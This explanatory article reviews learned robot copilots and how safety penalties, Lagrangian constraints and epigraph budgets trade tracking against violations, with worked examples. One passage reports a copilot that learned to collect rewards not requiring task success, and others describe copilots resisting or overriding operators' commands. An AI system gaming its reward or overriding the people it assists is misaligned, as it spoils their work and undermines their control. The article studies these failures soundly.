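These rules penalise corrections only lightly. The copilot has seven outputs (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), each scaled to run from −1 to 1. Pushing one of them to its limit gives a correction of size 1. Rewards lose 0.5% of their value for each step of delay, and with that discount the success bonus alone would offset the penalty for a correction of size 1 at every step for about 180 steps, or 12 seconds. The 2020 copilot had to minimise the size of its corrections, but here a copilot that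 finishes more tasks by correcting more will usually score higher.

The reward accounts for safety only through fixed penalties for force and failure, and it doesn't limit how often the arm may press too hard.

To prepare the copilot for the real arm, the team varied the simulated controller's settings by up to 5% and added random errors, typically about 2 millimetres, to the reported positions of the parts. They then used it on the real arm without retraining.

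### How far the correction can move the arm

The executed command is a = a_h + c·a_r, where c is a fixed scale that converts the copilot's output into real distances and angles. (Rotations combine by multiplication, but the idea is the same.)

Here the operator commands a target position, whereas the drone pilots commanded thrust and rotation. This protects the operator, because corrections to a position can't accumulate. If c allowed 2 centimetres in each direction, the arm's target would stay within 2 centimetres of the operator's along each axis, however long the copilot kept correcting it, so the operator could always pull the arm away. With velocity commands, a small steady correction could carry the arm across the table.

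So the operator's authority depends heavily on c, but Sha and colleagues don't report its value. They describe two other limits, but these restrain the arm as a whole. One caps how far the joints can move in a single step, with or without the copilot. The other makes the arm yield on contact like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, so a target 5 millimetres inside a solid surface produces a push of about 5 newtons.

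### Results with simulated operators

For comparison, the team trained a second residual copilot with a surrogate that uses a neural network to imitate the operator. They also built two guided diffusion copilots, which generate commands resembling their training data while the operator's command steers the result. One learned from the operator recordings and the other from 2,000 successful runs generated with the team's own copilot.

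They tested each copilot with five simulated pilots, and the table below shows results for three of them. The scores measure progress. For the gear and the peg, 1 means the gripper reached its goal and 0 means it ended at least 15 centimetres away. For the nut, the score depends on how much of the turning remained. Each cell lists the scores for the gear, the peg and the nut, in that order.

| Copilot | Nearest-neighbour pilot | Imitated pilot | Expert pilot |
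|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 0.85, 0.16 | 0.84, 0.71, 0.03 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.61 |
| Guided diffusion, operator data | 0.66, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.63, 0.52, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.53, 0.01 |
| Guided diffusion, expert data | 0.95, 0.90, 0.27 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.34 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.28 |
| Residual, trained on imitated pilot | 0.86, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.44, 0.00 |
| Residual, trained on nearest-neighbour pilot | 1.00, 0.99, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.83, 0.21 | 0.98, 0.93, 0.74 |

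The copilot trained on the nearest-neighbour pilot gives the best result in most columns and makes the weaker pilots much better. But it lowers the expert's score for inserting the peg from 0.99 to 0.93. This small drop matters because the task counts as done only within 2.5 millimetres of the goal, and the expert finished 1.5 millimetres away on average when working alone but about 10 millimetres away with help.

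The copilot trained on the imitated pilot did clearer harm. It lowered the expert's peg score from 0.99 to 0.44 and made even its own training pilot worse at all three tasks. Sha and colleagues suggest that it seldom succeeded during training, so it learned to collect rewards that didn't require success, such as those for keeping the gripper upright. The 2020 drone copilot similarly steadied the drone but kept its pilot from reaching its destination. The drop in the expert's score also shows that the permitted corrections are large enough to spoil a nearly perfect operator's work, since this copilot had the same training set-up apart from the pilot.

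Guided diffusion lowered the expert pilot's score on the nut-threading task. The pilot scored 0.61 alone and 0.28 with the better diffusion copilot, even though both had learned from the same successful runs. Threading a nut requires a sustained turn about one axis, and steering one competent model with another seems to have disrupted that turn.

### Tests with people

Sixteen male students aged 20 to 30 took part. The twelve novices did either the gear or the peg task, and the four experienced operators threaded nuts. Each person alternated between working alone and working with the copilot, with 10 trials per method for the gear, 8 for the peg and 5 for the nut.

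Sha and colleagues report higher success rates with the copilot on all three tasks, and generally shorter completion times. In nut threading, success improved by up to 30%, but that estimate comes from only 20 trials per method (four operators, five trials each). The project page shows larger gains for individual participants. One went from 40% to 100% success with the nut. Another cut the average time for the gear from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds, and a third cut the time for the peg from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds.

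Participants also reported less workload and more satisfaction. These ratings deserve some caution because, unlike in the 2020 study, the experimenters announced the method before each trial, and an instruction sheet had explained how the copilot would help.

The study measured success, time and opinion, but not how much the executed commands differed from the operator's. The closest substitute is a questionnaire item about "correct intent", on which novices in the gear-meshing task rated the copilot higher than the one trained on the imitated pilot. The difference between commands would be easy to calculate, since the project page replays the operator's actions, the corrections and their sum side by side.

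Another experiment suggests that the departures were considerable. The team trained one autonomous program to mesh gears by imitating assisted demonstrations and another by imitating unassisted ones, with the same number of successful demonstrations in each set. The first program completed 9 of 20 insertions and the second completed none. Sha and colleagues attribute this to more consistent alignment, timing and approach in the assisted demonstrations. Such consistency is useful in training data, but it means that the copilot had removed some of the differences in how people moved.

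### When the operator wants something else

The instruction sheet told participants that the copilot would complete the insertion once the arm was near the hole. Everyone in the study wanted the peg in the hole, so when the copilot helped complete the task, it was also following the operator's wishes.

Suppose a technician holds the peg just above the hole to check for a metal chip. The copilot's training rewarded inserting the peg and never rewarded waiting, so the copilot may push the peg in. Or suppose the nut has gone on crooked and the operator wants to unscrew it. The success reward counted only tightening turns, so the copilot had no reason to learn to help with loosening and might resist it.

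Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, writing that a group of copilots that includes this one "may struggle with unseen tasks or behaviors outside that distribution".

Sha and colleagues' main answer is that the copilot makes only local corrections and leaves the larger movement to the operator. In the peg task, for example, it steadies the gripper above the peg, but the operator decides when to grasp. This is convincing when the arm is far from the parts, because the correction can't accumulate. It is much weaker close to the hole, where a few millimetres determine whether the peg goes in.

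They also cite the copilot's good results with unfamiliar pilots. Those pilots differed in skill, delay and noise, but they were all trying to complete the same tasks. Testing the objection would require pilots with other goals, such as pulling a peg out.

A copilot trained only for safety largely avoids this conflict, because almost no operator wants to crash. It can still obstruct people, as the drone copilot did, but it doesn't need information about what they are trying to do. However, safety alone gives little help with assembly. A peg resting lightly beside its hole is already safe, so a safety reward gives the copilot no incentive to move it. The success reward makes the copilot useful for assembly but also ties it to particular goals.

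One remedy is to assist less when the goal is uncertain. The analysis in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) finds that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as the surroundings become more constrained. Assembly is tightly constrained, so strong assistance makes sense as long as the goal is certain.

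Fu and colleagues put a version of this into practice. A language model proposes goals that fit the scene, and the robot compares the person's joystick movements with the movements each goal would require. If every goal would take the robot in the wrong direction, the person gets full control. Even when the robot is confident, its command makes up only 10% of the blend. Eleven of 12 participants preferred this system to the alternatives, which included unassisted control and the blending system by Zhou and colleagues, which some complained "often resisted their inputs". However, the experiment did not include a residual copilot. The new system reduced the time people spent steering, but its success rates and completion times were similar to those of unassisted control.

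Yielding to a person who disagrees can also improve success. Zhou and colleagues tested a blend that gives the person more weight the more the two commands differ in direction. In simulation, this blend succeeded in 75.0% of trials, more than either the equal blend or full control by the person.

### Correcting for delay

Some corrections are meant only to make the robot follow the operator more closely. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, Deng and Yang (2026) consider a follower arm that copies a distant leader arm over a network with random delays. If the follower reacts directly to old positions that arrive at irregular intervals, it starts to oscillate.

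Their system first estimates where the leader is now. A neural network with a memory of recent movements predicts the leader's motion from the last position received, and starts again from each new one. A conventional controller, the nominal policy here, then computes the torques needed to follow that estimate, and a learned correction adds to them:

τ = τ_nominal + τ_correction

The reward subtracts 10 times the squared position error, 5 times the squared velocity error, and a very small penalty for large correcting torques. Under this reward, helping the operator can hardly differ from obeying the operator, because the correction scores best when the follower matches the leader.

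The simulated follower's tip was an average of 3.7 centimetres from the leader's when total delays varied between 90 and 290 milliseconds. An earlier learning method that also predicts the leader's state averaged 10 centimetres, and a conventional controller without prediction averaged 67. On a real arm, without retraining, the new system's error was 4.5 centimetres. The leader followed a scripted looping path, with no human operator. Deng and Yang did not test their system with the learned correction switched off, so the state estimate may account for much of the gain.

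Training handles safety with a fixed penalty of 5 points per step for each of three violations: a joint outside its limits, a tracking error above 0.5 radians, or an estimation error above 0.3 radians. Deng and Yang call these hard constraints, but training can trade violations for better tracking, as with any other penalty, and they don't report how often violations occurred.

Suppose a leader device commanded a joint angle 0.4 radians beyond the follower's limit. The penalty per step would be 1.6 points for stopping at the limit, because of the tracking error, and 5 for following the command, so the follower should stop. At 0.6 radians beyond, the penalty for stopping would be 3.6 points plus 5 more for the large tracking error, so breaking the limit would bring the lower penalty. Deng and Yang's two arms are identical, so their leader can't send such a command, but a different hand controller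 could.

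## Why one penalty weight can fail: a lane-keeping test

A large enough tracking error could outweigh Deng and Yang's fixed penalty for breaking a joint limit. Yun and colleagues deliberately created the same conflict in a simulated lane-keeping test, where a vehicle had to follow a path that swung out of its lane, much as an operator might give a dangerous command.

The lane extends 1.8 metres to each side of its centre line, and the path weaves 2.5 metres to each side every 10 seconds. The path therefore lies outside the lane 49% of the time, by up to 0.7 metres. A policy set the vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn 20 times a second for 20 seconds. A drive counted as safe only if the vehicle stayed in the lane, and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction, at every step.

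This path sometimes leaves the lane, so no safe vehicle can follow it exactly. The smallest root-mean-square lateral error a safe vehicle can have is 0.35 metres, which it would get by following the path inside the lane and running along the lane's edge the rest of the time. Driving straight down the middle would give an error of 1.77 metres.

No person took part in the test. The path was a scripted sine wave, and the policy produced the whole command instead of correcting someone else's. A driver who felt the vehicle hold back at the edge might stop steering outwards or might push harder, but the scripted path could not react. The test therefore measures how well a method handles a dangerous request, but not how well it works with a person.

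### Eight methods on one path

Two of the methods subtracted a fixed safety penalty of λ points from the reward for every unsafe step, with the penalty weight λ set to either 1 or 1,000. Two others, the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), used a constraint that counted each unsafe step as 1 and set a ceiling of zero on the total. The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training, while CPO restricts each training update to changes that it predicts will respect the ceiling.

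The remaining four check every command before the vehicle executes it. CBF-RL uses a filter that limits how fast a function of the state, called a control barrier function, can decrease, so that the vehicle stays inside a safe set. Model predictive shielding accepts a command if a backup policy could still recover afterwards, and otherwise hands control to that policy. The last two are versions of Yun and colleagues' method, one with a hand-designed backup policy and one with a learned one.

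The team trained 10 models with each method and tested each model on 1,000 drives. The lateral errors below are averages over the middle half of each method's 10 models.

| Method | Lateral error | Safe drives, all models | Safe drives, worst model | Farthest outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 0% | 8.12 m |
| Penalty, λ = 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |
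| Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 0% | 1.03 m |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 0% | 76.94 m |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
| Own method, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |
| Own method, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

The low penalty had the same lateral error as the new method with a learned backup, but almost every drive with the low penalty was unsafe, while the new method had no unsafe drives. The high penalty also prevented every violation, but with about twice the error. The Lagrangian method tracked the path well but was usually unsafe, and CPO did badly on both tracking and safety. CBF-RL was safe but tracked the path only about as well as driving straight down the middle would. Yun and colleagues attribute CBF-RL's poor tracking to an overcautious barrier function, and the shielding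 method's violations to rapid switching at the edge of the lane.

### How the new method works

The backup policy has to return the vehicle to a region already proved safe, where a simple controller takes over. This region covers states close to driving straight along the centre line at 5 metres per second, and it extends only 21 centimetres to each side of the line.

The team then trained the backup policy to return to this region from elsewhere in the lane. The policy receives a reward of 0.92^N if the vehicle arrives after N steps, and no reward if the vehicle breaks a limit first. Arriving in 5 steps gives 0.66 and arriving in 10 gives 0.43, so the policy learns to return quickly.

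Finally, a second policy learns to follow the path. Whenever it proposes a command u_p, a last layer of the program solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to u being in K

K is a set of commands after which the backup policy can still bring the vehicle home within one second. The program recomputes K at every step by simulating the backup policy's path. If the proposed command is in K, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the vehicle executes the nearest command in K. The whole calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

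A better backup policy makes K larger, so the layer has to correct less. The learned backup could rescue the vehicle from 33% of the states checked, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one, and lateral error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres.

In a second test, a simulated drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top lies above a 3-metre ceiling. Adding the layer only after training kept the drone safe, but training with the layer in place cut the position error by a further 45%. Without the layer, the drone trained with it flew above the ceiling on every flight, because its policy had learned to rely on the layer.

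The comparison favours the four methods that check commands, because they all had an exact model of how the vehicle moves, while the penalty and constraint methods had to learn by trial and error.

### What the two weights can show

The team tried only two penalty weights, a thousandfold apart, so the lane test can't show that every weight fails. The reward formula gives some idea of what other weights would do. A lateral error of e metres reduces the reward by 50(e/1.8)² points per step. When the path is 0.7 metres outside the lane, a vehicle that stays at the edge loses 7.6 points per step. With λ = 1, a vehicle that leaves the lane loses only 1 point per step, so leaving gives the higher reward once the path is more than 25 centimetres outside.

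A weight of 10 should therefore be enough to make the penalty for leaving the lane outweigh the gain. A weight of 1,000 should be harmless too, since a perfectly trained vehicle would still run along the edge, with an error not far above 0.35 metres. In practice the error was 1.11 metres.

The likely reason is that this kind of training tries random variations on each command. Near the edge, some of those variations take the vehicle outside, which incurs a penalty of 1,000 points per step, so the policy learns to stay away from the edge. A weight of 10 might have done better, but nobody tested it.

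The high penalty did much less harm on the drone. It kept 99.9% of flights below the ceiling with a position error of 1.14 metres, while the low penalty kept 47.3% below it with an error of 1.00 metres. The drones started from a policy that could already fly the loop, which may have helped. The new method did better than either penalty, with an error of 0.59 metres and no violations.

### One weight for two dangers

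The problem is easier to see with a copilot that controls only speed. Let h be the speed the operator commands, L the highest safe speed and u the speed the robot executes. The copilot minimises

(u − h)² + λ·max(0, u − L)

The first term penalizes departures from the operator command. The second is the safety penalty, which is zero up to the limit and then grows in proportion to the excess.

If h is below L, the best choice is u = h for any weight, so a safe command goes through unchanged. If h is above L, setting the derivative to zero gives u = h − λ/2. The executed speed falls as the weight λ grows, until it reaches L at λ = 2(h − L), and it stays at L for larger weights.

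Suppose the operator commands a speed of 4 where the limit is 1. The weight λ must be at least 6 to keep the robot within the limit. At λ = 2, the robot still moves at 3. A command of 10 would require a weight of 18, so the designer has to choose a weight large enough for the fastest command anyone will ever give.

An enormous weight would be the right choice if the copilot always knew the limit. Weights of 6 and 6,000 have the same effect on a command of 4, and neither changes a safe command.

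The trouble starts when the copilot can't see the limit. Take a command of 1 that is usually safe. With probability 0.1, however, there is a hazard that the robot can't detect, and the limit is 0.5. The copilot now minimises the average cost:

(u − 1)² + 0.1λ·max(0, u − 0.5)

The best output is u = 1 − 0.05λ, until it reaches 0.5 at λ = 10. The same weight therefore has these two effects:

| Weight λ | Command of 4, known limit of 1 | Command of 1, possible hidden limit of 0.5 |
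|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

A weight of λ = 6 is just enough to stop the obvious danger, but it also slows a command that is safe nine times out of ten from 1 to 0.7, whereas λ = 2 would slow it only to 0.9. When the hazard is present, 0.7 is still too fast.

A designer might reasonably want 1 in the middle column and 0.9 in the last one, to obey a known limit strictly and accept a small risk from an unlikely one. No single weight produces that pair. A single ceiling on the average violation doesn't either, because it would apply the same Lagrange multiplier λ to both commands. The designer has to treat the two dangers separately, for example with a hard limit for the known one and a penalty for the uncertain one.

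Squaring the excess creates another problem. If the copilot minimises (u − h)² + λ(u − L)² above the limit, the best output exceeds the limit by

u − L = (h − L)/(1 + λ)

With h = 4 and L = 1, the excess is 1 at λ = 2, 0.1 at λ = 29 and 0.01 at λ = 299. No finite weight brings it to zero. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a very small excess adds almost no penalty but still brings the robot closer to the operator's command. A designer can compensate for a small excess by setting the limit in the penalty slightly below the real one, but the margin needed depends on how extreme the commands are.

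### From reckless to inert

In these examples, the output changes smoothly with the weight. It can also jump. Suppose that training could produce any of three copilots:

| Copilot | Tracking score (higher is better) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 1.0 | 10% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 2% |
| Inert | 0.4 | 0% |

Training picks the copilot that maximizes the tracking score minus λ times the violation rate in percentage points. The reckless copilot gets 1 − 10λ, the moderate one 0.5 − 2λ, and the inert one 0.4.

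The moderate copilot beats the inert one only if λ is below 0.05, and it beats the reckless one only if λ is above 0.0625, so no weight makes it the best of the three. At λ = 0.06, the reckless and inert copilots tie at 0.4, and the moderate one gets 0.38. If the weight is slightly smaller, the reckless copilot wins and the robot breaks the limit 10% of the time. If it is slightly larger, the inert copilot wins and the robot barely follows the operator. A designer who would accept the moderate copilot's 2% violation rate can never select it by adjusting λ.

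This happens because the trade-off curve has a dent. The straight line between the reckless and inert copilots passes through a tracking score of 0.52 at a violation rate of 2%, and the moderate copilot lies below that line. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed weighted sum can only reach points on the outer envelope of the curve.

The paper's own example minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Adding the constraint as a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. This gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1, which breaks the limit. For every weight above 1 it gives x = 0, which is needlessly cautious.

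Something similar has happened in actual training. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an older experiment with a game in which an agent has to remove some patterns from a grid without disturbing others. Below a penalty weight of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference. Above it, the agent soon stopped doing the task and stopped causing damage. No setting in between worked well, because performance collapsed before safety improved. The trade-off was more gradual when the task was to create patterns, so the change isn't always abrupt.

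Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

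A weight that works for one task may also be useless for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares eight weights. The agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned without a penalty at tested weights up to 1 in a simple grid world, up to 10 in two robot simulations and up to 30 in two others.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences, such as smooth motion, where no particular threshold matters. But they object to using a fixed weight for a requirement the system must meet, because lowering the weight relaxes the requirement without anyone having to say so.

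### How the training operator affects the weight

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) note that the right penalty weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities (how likely each state is to follow another). For a copilot, the environment includes the operator. A clumsier operator makes dangerous states more likely, so the same weight has a different effect with a different operator.

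In the hidden-hazard example, if the command is dangerous with probability p, the best output is 1 − pλ/2, but never below 0.5. With λ = 6, training with an operator who errs 1% of the time produces a copilot that outputs 0.97. The output falls to 0.7 if the operator errs 10% of the time, and to 0.5 at 20%. The last copilot would needlessly halve a careful person's speed, because it can't distinguish a careful command from a careless one.

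Schaff and Walter's drone copilot may have overridden people too often partly for this reason, since the pilots it trained with crashed in 90% of their flights. A constraint doesn't remove the problem, because training also tunes the multiplier to whoever supplies the commands.

### What a limit on the average allows

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) sets a typical constraint, allowing its simulated agent an average of up to 5 steps per episode in forbidden cells. We can learn little about the worst case from such an average. Suppose a vehicle's farthest distance outside its lane on each drive must average no more than 1 centimetre. The vehicle could meet this limit by straying 1 centimetre on every drive, or by straying 10 metres on one drive in a thousand and staying in its lane on the rest.

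Counting unsafe steps instead of measuring distance hides how severe they are. In the lane-keeping test, a step 1 centimetre outside the lane counted the same as one 77 metres outside. Discounting can also hide later violations. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a violation after 400 steps has less than 2% of the weight of one at the start.

A designer can penalize severe violations more heavily, or set the ceiling on violations to zero so that even a rare disaster would exceed it. Yun and colleagues set the ceiling to zero, and neither constraint method met it.

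### A suitable multiplier exists in theory

One mathematical answer to the jump is to choose between copilots at random, which fills in the dent in the trade-off curve. Suppose the robot picks the reckless copilot with 20% probability and the inert one with 80% before each flight. The violation rate is 0.2 × 10% = 2%. The average tracking score is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is higher than the moderate copilot's 0.5 at the same violation rate.

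Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this works in general. To see what their title means, take a ceiling of 2% and calculate, for each λ, the highest value that any copilot can achieve of

tracking score − λ(violation rate − 2)

This value is never lower than the best tracking score possible under the ceiling, because the second term never lowers the score of a copilot that meets the ceiling. The duality gap is the difference between that best score and the lowest value over all λ, which here is 0.52, at λ = 0.06. Without random mixing, the best copilot under the ceiling is the moderate one, which scores 0.5, so the gap is 0.02. Mixing raises the best score to 0.52 and reduces the gap to zero.

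The theorem requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, and a search over all randomised policies. The key step in the proof is that for any two policies, there is a third whose expected rewards and costs are a weighted average of theirs, so the trade-off curve can't bend inward.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated agent that had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly at each value of λ, the gap effectively vanished. Based on this theorem, Girstl and colleagues write that Lagrangian training is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy "in the limit of infinite data".

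So a right multiplier can exist, but knowing it isn't enough to find the right copilot. At λ = 0.06, the reckless copilot, the inert copilot and every mixture of the two get the same score, so the penalised objective gives no reason to choose the 20–80 mixture.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. As the multipliers rise and fall, the agent's policy switches abruptly between extremes. The agent meets the requirements when averaged over the whole run, but its policy at any given moment doesn't. A designer who stops training and installs the latest copilot could therefore get either the reckless one or the inert one.

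The proposed remedy is to give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating it while the robot is in use, so that the multiplier reflects past shortfalls. A copilot would then apply stricter control after a run of violations and looser control after a run of safe flights. Some newer robots also leave the weight adjustable after training.

An operator may not want either kind of mixture. With the 20–80 copilot, one flight in five is reckless, and the same stick movement gets a different response from one day to the next. Many pilots would surely prefer the moderate copilot, which behaves consistently and tracks only slightly worse on average. Consistency doesn't count as a benefit in the theorem unless the designer adds it to the reward or the constraints.

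The theorem also assumes a more flexible policy than training usually produces. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for neural networks that can approximate any randomised policy, but they acknowledge that the usual networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can vary its commands around one value, but it can't choose at random between two quite different commands in the same situation.

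Exact optimisation is an even stronger assumption. With a ceiling of zero, the average cost can never be below it, so the simple update rule can only raise λ. With perfect optimisation at every step, the vehicle in the lane-keeping test should eventually have stopped leaving its lane, but 70% of the Lagrangian models' drives were unsafe.

With ceilings above zero, the multiplier can also overshoot and oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this causes violations during training. They reduced the overshoot and oscillation by adjusting the multiplier according to the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. Constraints can still be useful in practice, and researchers have since tested one on a surgical robot.

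The gap can also reappear when the designer isn't sure how the robot will behave. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities can take any value in a range and the policy has to allow for the worst case. In that example the gap is positive, and it closes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

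### The cost of not knowing

The penalty causes some of the trouble in these examples, and a different method can avoid it. A hard limit on each command removes the excess that a squared penalty leaves. It also reduces a command of 4 to a known limit of 1 without affecting how the copilot treats uncertain hazards. Searching directly for the best single copilot with a violation rate of at most 2% would find the moderate copilot.

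But no method can avoid needless corrections if it must always prevent a hazard it can't detect. If a command of 1 is dangerous one time in ten, and the robot's sensor readings are the same every time, a copilot that must never exceed the hidden limit has to slow the robot to 0.5 every time, even though nine out of ten of those corrections are needless. A safety filter would do this, just as a penalty with λ = 10 does.

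Better information, such as a sensor that always detects the hazard, would help here in a way that a better training objective can't. The copilot could then leave the command at 1 in the nine safe cases and reduce it to 0.5 in the hazardous one. The average correction would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, with no violations.

The lane-keeping test did not include this drawback, because the new method had the exact position of the lane as well as its model of the vehicle. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. If the new method had to allow a margin for wind, its vehicle would probably lose some of its advantage over the cautious, high-penalty vehicle.

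## A surgical robot: penalty against constraint

In the lane-keeping test, both methods that set a limit of zero violations still produced unsafe drives. The epigraph formulation is another way to set such a limit. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares it with ordinary safety penalties on a simulated surgical tool.

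### Two forces on one tool

In haptic shared control, the person and the robot both apply force to the same tool, and the tool responds to the sum:

f_total = u_H + u_R

Here u_H is the operator command and u_R is the correction. The robot could push with up to 0.04 newtons along each axis (about the weight of 4 grams), and the operator with up to 0.03 or 0.04 newtons, so the robot was always strong enough to cancel the operator's push.

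Unlike the earlier copilots, this one doesn't receive the operator's command. Its six inputs are the tool's velocity along three axes, distance from a reference path, distance from the obstacle and progress, so it can react to a dangerous push only once the tool has begun to move. The reward is based on the assumption that the operator wants to follow the reference path, not on how closely the robot follows the operator's commands, much as the assembly copilot's reward was based on the assumption that everyone wanted the peg in the hole.

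During training, a model took the operator's place, and the team compared two versions. The fixed operator is a virtual spring and damper that pulls the tool towards a point up to 4 centimetres ahead on the straight path. It never steers around anything, so only the robot can avoid the obstacle. The learned operator is a second neural network that starts with no human data and trains alongside the robot for a shared reward. The team describes it as a computational training partner and doesn't claim that it behaves like a person. In the final test, two people replaced these models.

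The task represents guiding an instrument before it touches tissue. The tool has to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle, rejoin the path and come within 1 centimetre of the goal in 20 seconds. The obstacle is a sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres, a cube with 8-centimetre sides, or a hollow, perforated cone whose walls cross the path in two places. Touching the obstacle doesn't end the attempt, and the simulated tool can pass through it.

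### Four regions and their rewards

The reward depends on how far the tool is from the obstacle's surface:

| Region | Distance from surface | Task terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open space | 15 mm or more | Reward for progress, penalty for leaving the path | None |
| B: skirting | 7.5 to 15 mm | Reward for moving along the surface, penalty for straying from a 10 mm clearance | Penalty for moving towards the obstacle |
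| C: danger | 7.5 mm or less | None | Penalties for being there and for moving closer, or one larger penalty for touching |
| D: rejoining | 7.5 to 15 mm, with the obstacle behind | Reward for progress, penalty for leaving the path | Penalty for moving towards the obstacle, reward for moving away |

In every region there are also rewards for approaching and reaching the goal, and penalties for the force that either side uses.

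Two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, add all these terms into one reward. MADDPG learns to predict the value of the two sides' joint actions and uses that prediction to adjust each side's policy. rMAPPO is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation whose networks retain information from recent steps.

The epigraph method keeps the task terms and drops the safety terms. In their place it uses a separate signal, h, which is positive when the tool is unsafe. With d as the distance from the surface in millimetres, the safe values are

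h = −(d − 0.5)/15, but never below −1

When the tool is 8 millimetres from the obstacle, for example, h is −0.5. If the tool touches the obstacle or comes within half a millimetre of it, h jumps to at least 0.5. Safety isn't fully separated from the task reward, which still includes the penalty for straying from a 10-millimetre clearance.

### A budget instead of a weight

Let J be the task cost, which here is the task reward with its sign reversed. The robot should minimise J while keeping h at or below zero. The epigraph formulation adds a variable z, which is an upper limit on J:

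minimise z, subject to h ≤ 0 and J ≤ z

This has the same solution, because the lowest limit that J can meet is the lowest achievable J. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h and J − z is no more than zero, so the problem splits in two. For any given z, training looks for the policy that minimises

max(h, J − z)

A separate search then finds the smallest z for which that minimum is zero or less. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) describes z as a "cost budget" for staying safe.

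The three imaginary copilots from the previous section show how this works. Suppose the limit on violations is 2%. Let J be 1 minus the tracking score, and let h be the violation rate minus 2, in percentage points. The last three columns give max(h, J − z):

| Copilot | J | h | z = 0.4 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
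| Inert | 0.6 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A budget of 0.4 is too small, because even the best copilot scores above zero. The smallest budget that works is 0.5, which leads to the moderate copilot, an outcome that no penalty weight could produce. A budget of 0.7 leads to the inert copilot, because when the budget is larger than necessary, the formula rewards extra safety more than better tracking.

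In the surgical study, h describes the worst moment still to come in the attempt (with some discounting), so a long run of safe steps can't average out one collision. The policy takes z as an input and learns to act under different budgets. While the robot is running, the program repeatedly searches for the smallest z at which a safety critic, a network that predicts h, outputs −0.05 or less. The −0.05 threshold corresponds to a clearance of 1.25 millimetres.

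The margin allows for the critic's errors. The surgical team adapted its method from *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), which measured the margin's effect in a simulated task for three robots. Without a margin, 93.4% of the robots stayed safe. With the largest margin tested, all of them did, but the task cost rose by about a quarter.

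The budget still has to be right. In So and Fan's simulation of an F-16 flying near the ground, a fixed budget of 1.8 kept 86% of flights safe, but only 2% settled at the target altitude. With a budget of zero, 79% were safe and 84% settled. When the best budget was searched for in each situation, 82% were safe and 84% settled.

### Why a multiplier can grow without limit

The usual alternative is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. When the limit on violations is zero, as in the lane-keeping test, λ can rise but never fall.

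This matters because λ also multiplies the policy's updates. If C is the total violation, the two methods push the policy in these directions:

Lagrangian: ∇J + λ∇C

Epigraph: ∇h or ∇J, depending on whether h or J − z is larger

Suppose all these gradients have a size of 1. When λ is 5, a violation pushes on the policy five times as hard as the task does. If λ rises to 500, a single violation pushes 500 times as hard and can ruin a nearly trained policy. Changing z affects which gradient applies, but not its size. This is why the surgical team expected the epigraph method to train more steadily when the allowed violation is close to zero.

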